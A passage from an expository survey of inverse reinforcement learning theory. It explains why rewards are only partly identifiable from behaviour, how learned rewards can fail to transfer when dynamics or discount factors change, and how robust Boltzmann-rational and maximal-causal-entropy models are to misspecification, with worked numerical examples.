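Even exact frequencies may not be enough. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers labellers whose choices depend on how much attention they pay and on a default leaning towards one answer, as well as on the reward. For items i and j with rewards v_i and v_j, the log-odds of choosing i are

β_ij(v_i − v_j) + η_ij

where β_ij is attention and η_ij is the default. Any rewards at all can fit the data, because the defaults can make up the difference. If a labeller chooses i 75% of the time, the log-odds are 1.10. With β_ij = 1, this fits a reward difference of 1.10 and no default, but it also fits a difference of −1 and a default of 2.10. If all the defaults are zero but attention can vary freely between pairs, the choices show which item has the higher reward but not by how much. The noisy labeller is then no more informative than the perfect one.

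### Good news in the same environment

If the assumptions about the data hold, most of the sources in the table are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data. Skalse and colleagues show this for exact returns, for noisy comparisons of trajectories or fragments, and for all three kinds of policy. Noiseless comparisons are the exception because they reveal only the order of trajectories, and an environment with random outcomes may require choices that the order doesn't settle, like the one between x and the gamble. In a deterministic environment the order is enough, since the agent can follow the highest-ranked trajectory from its starting state.

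Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. A reward learned from a Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy therefore ranks every policy correctly, including the bad ones.

An optimal policy doesn't reveal this ranking, except in trivial environments, because it doesn't show how bad each mistake is. The ranking doesn't matter to a user who can compute the best policy exactly. But practical reinforcement learning often stops at an imperfect policy, and if the ranking is wrong, that policy may make the more harmful mistake.

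Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves strictly less ambiguity about the reward than either source alone if neither is at least as informative as the other. Q-functions and exact returns meet this condition, because S'-redistribution doesn't change Q-functions and some potential shaping doesn't change returns. Together they determine the reward of every transition the agent can reach. Any remaining change would have to be potential shaping that leaves all expected rewards the same. This requires Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s')] for every action, which only Φ = 0 satisfies when γ < 1. But most sources have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so Skalse and colleagues see more promise in data from several environments.

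### Bad news when the environment changes

S'-redistribution is harmless only while the dynamics stay the same. If an action leads to two states with probability 1/2 each, a redistribution that preserves its expected reward can change that expected reward in a new environment where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Rewards in the two next states | Expected reward at 0.5 and 0.5 | Expected reward at 0.9 and 0.1 |
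|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and −1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| −1 and 3 | 1 | −0.6 |

The last column could also take any other value. Rewards of 1 + x and 1 − x average 1 in the old environment for every x, but they average 1 + 0.8x in the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any target values assigned to the states and actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some S'-redistribution of the true reward, undetectable in the old environment, has exactly those expected values in the new one. For each such state and action, the redistributed rewards must satisfy two linear equations, one that preserves the old average and one that makes the new average equal the target. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are linearly independent.

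Skalse and Abate illustrate the result with a grid that wraps around at the edges. On a slippery floor, an agent that tries to go right lands on the square directly to its right or on either of the two diagonal squares next to that one, each with probability 1/3. A reward of −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal averages 1, the same as a reward of 1 for all three squares. If the floor stops being slippery, an agent that goes right gets −1 under the first reward but still gets 1 under the second.

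The theorem holds however small the change in the dynamics is, but a small change requires extreme rewards to produce the same error. If the probabilities in the example shift only to 0.51 and 0.49, an expected reward of 2.6 requires next-state rewards of 81 and −79. An analyst who can rule out such large rewards can limit the error.

Potential shaping causes a similar problem when the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop at another state on the way. With γ = 0.5, adding 50 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it doesn't change the value of the detour, because the later reward counts half as much. With γ = 0.6, the same change lowers that value by 10.

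### Does the problem depend on next-state rewards?

Skalse and colleagues point out that their transfer theorem applies only to rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward has the form R(s,a), it can't be redistributed across next states, so the Q-function determines it uniquely.

Assuming that the reward has the form R(s,a) does not resolve the ambiguity. In a single environment, an analyst can replace R(s,a,s') with its average over next states and lose nothing, but that average depends on the dynamics. Suppose an action leads to two equally likely next states, with true rewards of 3 and −1. An analyst who assumes the form R(s,a) will learn a reward of 1 and still predict 1 in a new environment where the first state has probability 0.9 and the correct value is 2.6. The assumption is safe when the reward comes from the action itself, such as the cost of fuel, but not when the agent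 cares about the outcome.

Potential shaping also survives the restriction. Skalse and colleagues suggest that for most environments the restriction rules out some potentials, because the shaping term γΦ(s') depends on the next state. But Skalse and Abate show that averaging this term over next states removes the dependence, so that every potential remains available:

R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

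The expectation uses the old dynamics, so R' is generally no longer a shaped version of R when the dynamics change. The swapped A/B world is an example, since its competing rewards depended only on the state and action. With rewards of this form, a Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy leaves one number per state undetermined, instead of one for each state-action pair whose dynamics have changed. This is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward will transfer.

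More data can help if the observer chooses which environments to collect it in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that selects environment dynamics from a given set. The resulting reward transfers to every environment in the set, with a worst-case loss that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories. For environments outside the set, the guarantee includes an extra error from aspects of the reward that no environment in the set reveals.

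### Acting without knowing the reward

Someone who can't collect more data still has to choose a policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* divides existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods pick any compatible reward and plan as if it were true. Worst-case methods choose the policy that minimises the largest loss over all compatible rewards. Average-case methods minimise the expected loss under some weighting of the compatible rewards.

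Suppose the probabilities in the new environment are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent can instead take a safe action with reward 1.2, and neither choice affects later rewards. If next-state rewards lie between −1 and 3, the agent could lose up to 1.8 in expected reward by taking the risky action instead of the safe one, and up to 1.4 by doing the reverse. A worst-case method that picks one of the two actions therefore selects the safe one. An average-case method that weights the compatible rewards equally does too, because the risky action's average value is 1, which is less than 1.2. If next-state rewards had no limits, either choice could lead to an unlimited loss, so the analyst has to restrict the set of compatible rewards before comparing losses.

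Average-case methods minimise the average loss over the compatible rewards, which is the same as planning with the average of those rewards (called the centroid when the weights are equal). This is because a policy's loss is the best achievable value minus the policy's own value. Only the policy's own value depends on which policy the user picks, and it is linear in the reward.

The weights are hard to choose. If all rewards with entries between −1 and 1 get equal weight, some policies are optimal for a larger share of the rewards than others. The paper instead limits the optimal values and the gaps between the best action and the rest. Each deterministic policy is then optimal for an equal share of the rewards, and the centroid has an explicit formula. The shares are equal in the environment where the expert acted, but they may not be in a new one, where the user needs the method.

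Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The follower chooses better actions exponentially more often, as an MCE agent does. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward only well enough to choose a good policy of its own.

Watching the follower respond to one fixed policy may not be enough even for this. Suppose a ranger patrols a site on half of all days, and a poacher chooses between going there and staying at home, which has reward 0. One poacher gets −2 when the ranger is present and 4 otherwise, while another gets 0 and 2 in the same two cases. Both expect 1 from going, so they behave identically. If the ranger patrols on 90% of days, the first expects −1.4 and mostly stays at home, but the second expects 0.2 and still goes more often than not. The ranger's policy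 has the same role as the transition probabilities did before.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, if the leader uses only one policy, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below a certain positive amount with probability above one half, whichever policy the leader uses and however many responses it observes. They therefore have the leader vary its policy, choosing the policies whose responses will be most informative. With K interactions and d features in the follower's reward, the loss is then at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can improve on the 1/√K rate in the hardest games, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions.

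## What happens when the assumed link between reward and behaviour is wrong

The theorems so far assume that the observer's behavioural model is true, but real people don't plan, discount the future or make mistakes exactly as an optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximal-causal-entropy (MCE) agent does. More data can't fix a wrong model, and a good fit doesn't show that the model is right, because any policy that takes every action with positive probability is exactly Boltzmann-rational for some reward and exactly MCE for another.

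### When a wrong model is good enough

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define when a wrong model does no harm. Let f be the model that the observer assumes, and let g be the process that really turns the agent's reward into behaviour. If the true reward is R⋆, the observer sees g(R⋆) and settles on some reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R⋆). Given a standard for when two rewards are equivalent, f is robust to misspecification with g under four conditions:

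1. If f(R1) = g(R2), then R1 and R2 are equivalent. This is the core of the definition, since it makes R_H equivalent to R⋆.
2. f can produce every policy that g can produce. Otherwise the observer might see behaviour that is impossible under the model, and the result would depend on how the algorithm reacts.
3. If f(R1) = f(R2), then R1 and R2 are equivalent, so the observer would get a good answer if the model were true. Without this condition, a model that gives the same policy for two very different rewards could pass just because g never produces that policy.
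4. f and g are different. Otherwise there is no misspecification.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence between rewards. Two rewards meet the weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one if they rank all policies in the same order, which means they differ only by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling.

If f meets the third condition, it tolerates g exactly when the agent always behaves as f predicts for some reward equivalent to the agent's own. A model can therefore tolerate an error only if its predictions vary between equivalent rewards.

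### What each model tolerates

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if the optimal policies must be right | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any process that takes every action with positive probability and whose most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones | A wrong temperature |
| MCE | A wrong temperature, and other errors that have no simple description | A wrong temperature |

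The optimality model assumes that an agent takes all the optimal actions and no others. Its behaviour then shows exactly which actions are optimal, so rewards that are equivalent by the weaker standard always lead to the same prediction. As a result, any departure from the model leads to a wrong answer. For example, if the agent in the A/B world chooses its preferred action 80% of the time, an observer using this model would conclude that staying and moving are equally good, because the agent does both.

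The Boltzmann-rational model does better by the weaker standard. Suppose an agent in the A/B world, with γ = 0.5, makes mistakes 10% of the time in both states, although it loses 1 by a mistake in A and 10 by a mistake in B. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with λ = 1 infers a loss of log 9 ≈ 2.20 per mistake in both states. The observer then identifies the right optimal policy but ranks other policies incorrectly. Starting in A, a policy that always stays there loses 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while a policy that always moves makes a mistake at every second step and loses 5 + 1.25 + … = 6.67. Under the inferred values, the total losses are 4.39 and 1.46, so the observer prefers the worse policy.

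The Boltzmann-rational model can lead to the wrong reward function when the data come from an MCE agent, because that agent's favourite action may not be optimal. Suppose one action leads to a state with a single good option worth 1, and another leads to a state with ten options worth 0.5 each. With λ = 1, an MCE agent values the first state at 1 and the second at 0.5 + log 10 = 2.80, because it gains from having many acceptable options. Someone who assumed the agent was Boltzmann-rational would wrongly conclude that the second state offers more reward. Skalse and Abate rank the MCE model between the other two for robustness, although it does as well as the Boltzmann-rational model by the stronger standard.

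In their longer 2026 journal article, Skalse and Abate explain why temperature is the exception. Suppose that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy, and that multiplying the reward by a positive constant causes none. Then we can shrink any reward towards zero without changing the policy, so every reward must produce the same policy as zero reward. A useful continuous model must therefore respond to the scale of the reward, and an error about scale doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

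### A wrong discount factor

Suppose the agent's discount factor is γ1 and the observer assumes γ2. Potential shaping at γ1 doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but we can rewrite it as

γ1Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ2Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ1 − γ2)Φ(s')

The part in brackets does not change which policies are optimal at γ2. The rest is a bonus for entering s', and it can have any size because Φ can take any value.

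In the A/B world with γ1 = 0.95 and γ2 = 0.9, suppose R is 0 in A and 1 in B. Shaping R with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −1000 gives R'. Under R', each step that ends in B has a penalty of 0.05 × 1000 = 50 at the assumed discount factor.

| Step | R | R' | R' without the part that is harmless at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | −950 | −50 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 51 | −49 |
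| Move from B to A | 1 | 1001 | 1 |

At 0.95, both rewards lead the agent to go to B and stay there. At 0.9, that is still the best policy under R, but under R' the best policy is to go to A and stay there. The observer sees the same behaviour whether the true reward is R or R', so no method of choosing a reward can be right in both cases.

Judging the answer at the true discount factor, 0.95, doesn't help. The observer's model assumes 0.9, so it can't distinguish between rewards that differ by potential shaping at 0.9, and some of those rewards have different optimal policies at 0.95. Skalse and Abate prove that every model whose policies are unaffected by potential shaping fails in this way however small the error in γ, whether the answer is judged at the assumed discount factor or the true one. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect the next state.

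Discount factors are hard to get exactly right. Analysts often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of how people discount vary widely. The example needs large rewards, but far smaller ones than −1000 would do, because any Φ(B) below −γ2/(γ1 − γ2) = −18 reverses the optimal policy. If the observer assumed 0.949 instead of 0.9, Φ(B) would have to be below −949. An observer who knew that rewards were small could therefore rule out some of these reversals, but could not learn that from the behaviour alone.

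### Wrong dynamics

Errors about the dynamics cause the same kind of problem through S'-redistribution. The earlier next-state rewards of 3 and −1, or −1 and 3, lead to the same behaviour when the two states are equally likely. But an observer who believes the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 calculates an expected reward of 2.6 for the first pair and −0.6 for the second. If another action gives 0.5 and neither choice affects later rewards, which action the observer considers better depends on which pair they use.

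Skalse and Abate prove that no model unaffected by S'-redistribution is robust to any error in the transition function τ, even one confined to a single state and action. This result covers every model that computes the policy from Q⋆.

Restricting rewards to the form R(s,a) removes S'-redistribution but does not solve the whole problem. Suppose the observer wrongly believes that the two actions in the A/B world have swapped effects. The action reward and the state reward from earlier still fit the behaviour equally well, but they have opposite best policies in the world the observer believes in.

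### How far apart are two rewards?

These results require the learned reward to give exactly the right optimal policies or ranking of policies. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor γ and transition function τ don't guarantee a nearly correct learned reward, although they had expected in 2023 that they would.

To do this they needed a measure of distance between rewards. The ordinary Euclidean distance won't do, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far away without changing its ranking of policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but have opposite rankings. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a STARC metric (short for "standardised reward comparison"), which takes three steps:

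1. Among all rewards that differ from R by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, find the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, unless the length is zero. Call the result s(R).
3. Compute d(R1,R2) = ½‖s(R1) − s(R2)‖₂.

The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. For the agent that made mistakes 10% of the time, the distance between the true and inferred rewards is about 0.48, even though both have the same optimal policy.

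The distance also bounds the harm from using the wrong reward. Suppose a user switches from one policy to another whose value under R2 is at least as high. The loss under R1, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times d(R1,R2). The worst-case loss is also at least another constant times d(R1,R2), so it is small if and only if the distance is small. Any other measure that gives both bounds agrees with this one up to constant factors.

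The new definition of robustness replaces "equivalent" with "at distance at most ε". Skalse and Abate prove that the three standard models fail it for every ε below 0.5 if there is any error in τ, or any error in γ in an environment where actions matter. Their proof uses pairs of true rewards that produce the same behaviour but are almost 1 apart under the wrong parameters, so no single inferred reward can be much closer than 0.5 to both. The longer article adds that such pairs exist for every policy the agent might show.

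A distance of 0.5 is large, though Skalse and Abate overstate it when they describe it as nearly orthogonal. Two standardised rewards at an angle θ have distance sin(θ/2), so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees, and a right angle corresponds to a distance of about 0.71. For small ε, a standardised reward can change by up to about 2ε and stay within distance ε. The conference paper gave this limit as ε, which the longer article corrects.

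### Small errors in the observed policy

An observer who estimates a policy from samples will get it slightly wrong even if the assumed model of behaviour is correct. Skalse and Abate show that a policy error of at most δ guarantees a reward error of at most ε if and only if, under the model, rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. No continuous model, including the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any positive δ.

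A Boltzmann-rational agent whose rewards differ only slightly between states behaves almost randomly. In the A/B world with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, such an agent leaves A 50.25% of the time if the reward is 0.02 higher in B than in A, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.02 lower. An error of half a percentage point in this probability can therefore reverse the inferred goal.

Skalse and Abate concede that this isn't too concerning by itself, since few agents of interest are nearly indifferent to everything. But requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't solve the problem. Rewards of 1000 in A and 1000.02 in B are large but produce the same near-random behaviour. A useful minimum has to apply to what remains of the reward after removing shaping and S'-redistribution.

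It also needs an upper bound. If a mistake reduces reward by 10 in A and by 100 in B, or the other way round, the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 20,000 choices in either state, so the two cases look almost the same. With both bounds, a small enough error in the policy guarantees a small error in the reward under the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models.

### Agents that discount in other ways

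The observer may also assume the wrong kind of discounting. Behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γ^t. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits, and 0 for going home. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better.

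Only exponential discounting avoids such reversals in every case. With any other discounting, "optimal" can mean at least three things. A resolute agent sticks to its first plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naïve agent makes a new plan at each step without foreseeing that it will change its mind, so it buys the membership and goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and goes home without buying the membership.

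An observer who assumed optimal behaviour with exponential discounting would have to conclude, wrongly, that the naïve agent made the purchase because it likes buying memberships or likes going home with one.

Skalse and Abate define noisy versions of all three agents, in the style of the Boltzmann-rational model, and ask what an observer can learn when the model is right. They study environments that always end within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights can add up to infinity over an endless future. Naïve and sophisticated behaviour each leave one free number per state, as Boltzmann-rational behaviour does, but the compatible rewards no longer have a simple formula. For resolute agents, whose choices can depend on the time, exactly what an observer can learn is still an open question.

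The remaining ambiguity matters if someone wants to use the reward with exponential discounting. Suppose the discount factor is γ and the observed agent's weight on a reward one step away is not equal to γ. Then in almost every environment, each reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the agent but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor γ. With k = 1 the agent's weight is 1/2, so the result covers every γ except 0.5. At γ = 0.5 the two kinds of discounting still give different weights to a reward two steps away (1/3 and 1/4), and in some environments rewards that produce the same behaviour again have different optimal policies. The paper leaves the effects of assuming the wrong discount function to later work.

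### Learning the behavioural model as well

We can't replace the assumed behavioural model with one learned from behaviour alone, because the same behaviour can come from an agent that maximises R, one that minimises −R, or one that follows a fixed rule and has no goal. More observations of that behaviour can't distinguish these explanations.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't identify the reward either, since a minus sign adds almost no complexity and a fixed rule with zero reward may be the simplest explanation of all. Armstrong and Mindermann proved impossibility results of this kind in their 2018 paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Skalse and Abate report that learning the reward and the behavioural model together from a single stream of data always allows degenerate solutions, even if the algorithm favours pairs that are jointly simple.

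The result does not rule out using extra information. If an observer already knows the reward in some tasks, they can use those tasks to learn how the agent turns rewards into actions, then apply that knowledge to other tasks. This works only if the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning a model of the agent's behaviour and its reward in two separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, met significant practical difficulties.

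Another approach is to build known human biases into the model by hand. In 2021, Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology. Skalse and Abate report that in these experiments, wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Those experiments are consistent with the theorems, which concern guarantees over all possible rewards and so can fail because of a single bad pair of rewards. Skalse and Abate describe a less demanding guarantee. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set with probability at least 1 − δ, and the algorithm picks a reward from that set whenever one fits the observed behaviour. If the model is robust within the set, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

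Knowing that the reward depends only on the state can greatly reduce the harm from assuming the wrong discount factor. The MCE agent in the A/B world, with λ = 1 and a true discount factor of 0.95, chooses its preferred action 80% of the time. If its reward depends only on the state, B gives 1.386/0.95 = 1.46 more than A. An observer who knows the reward has this form but assumes γ = 0.9 infers a difference of 1.386/0.9 = 1.54. This is about 6% too high, but the ranking of policies is still correct because the two rewards differ only by scale and a constant. If the reward were not restricted in this way, the same error in γ could reverse the optimal policy.

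The restriction has to be true, however, and an observer can't check this from the behaviour. Chan and colleagues' finding is good evidence that better models of human behaviour are worth building, but it covers only the rewards and environments they tested. An observer who can't rule out the troublesome rewards on other grounds has no guarantee that a nearly correct γ or τ will give a nearly correct reward.
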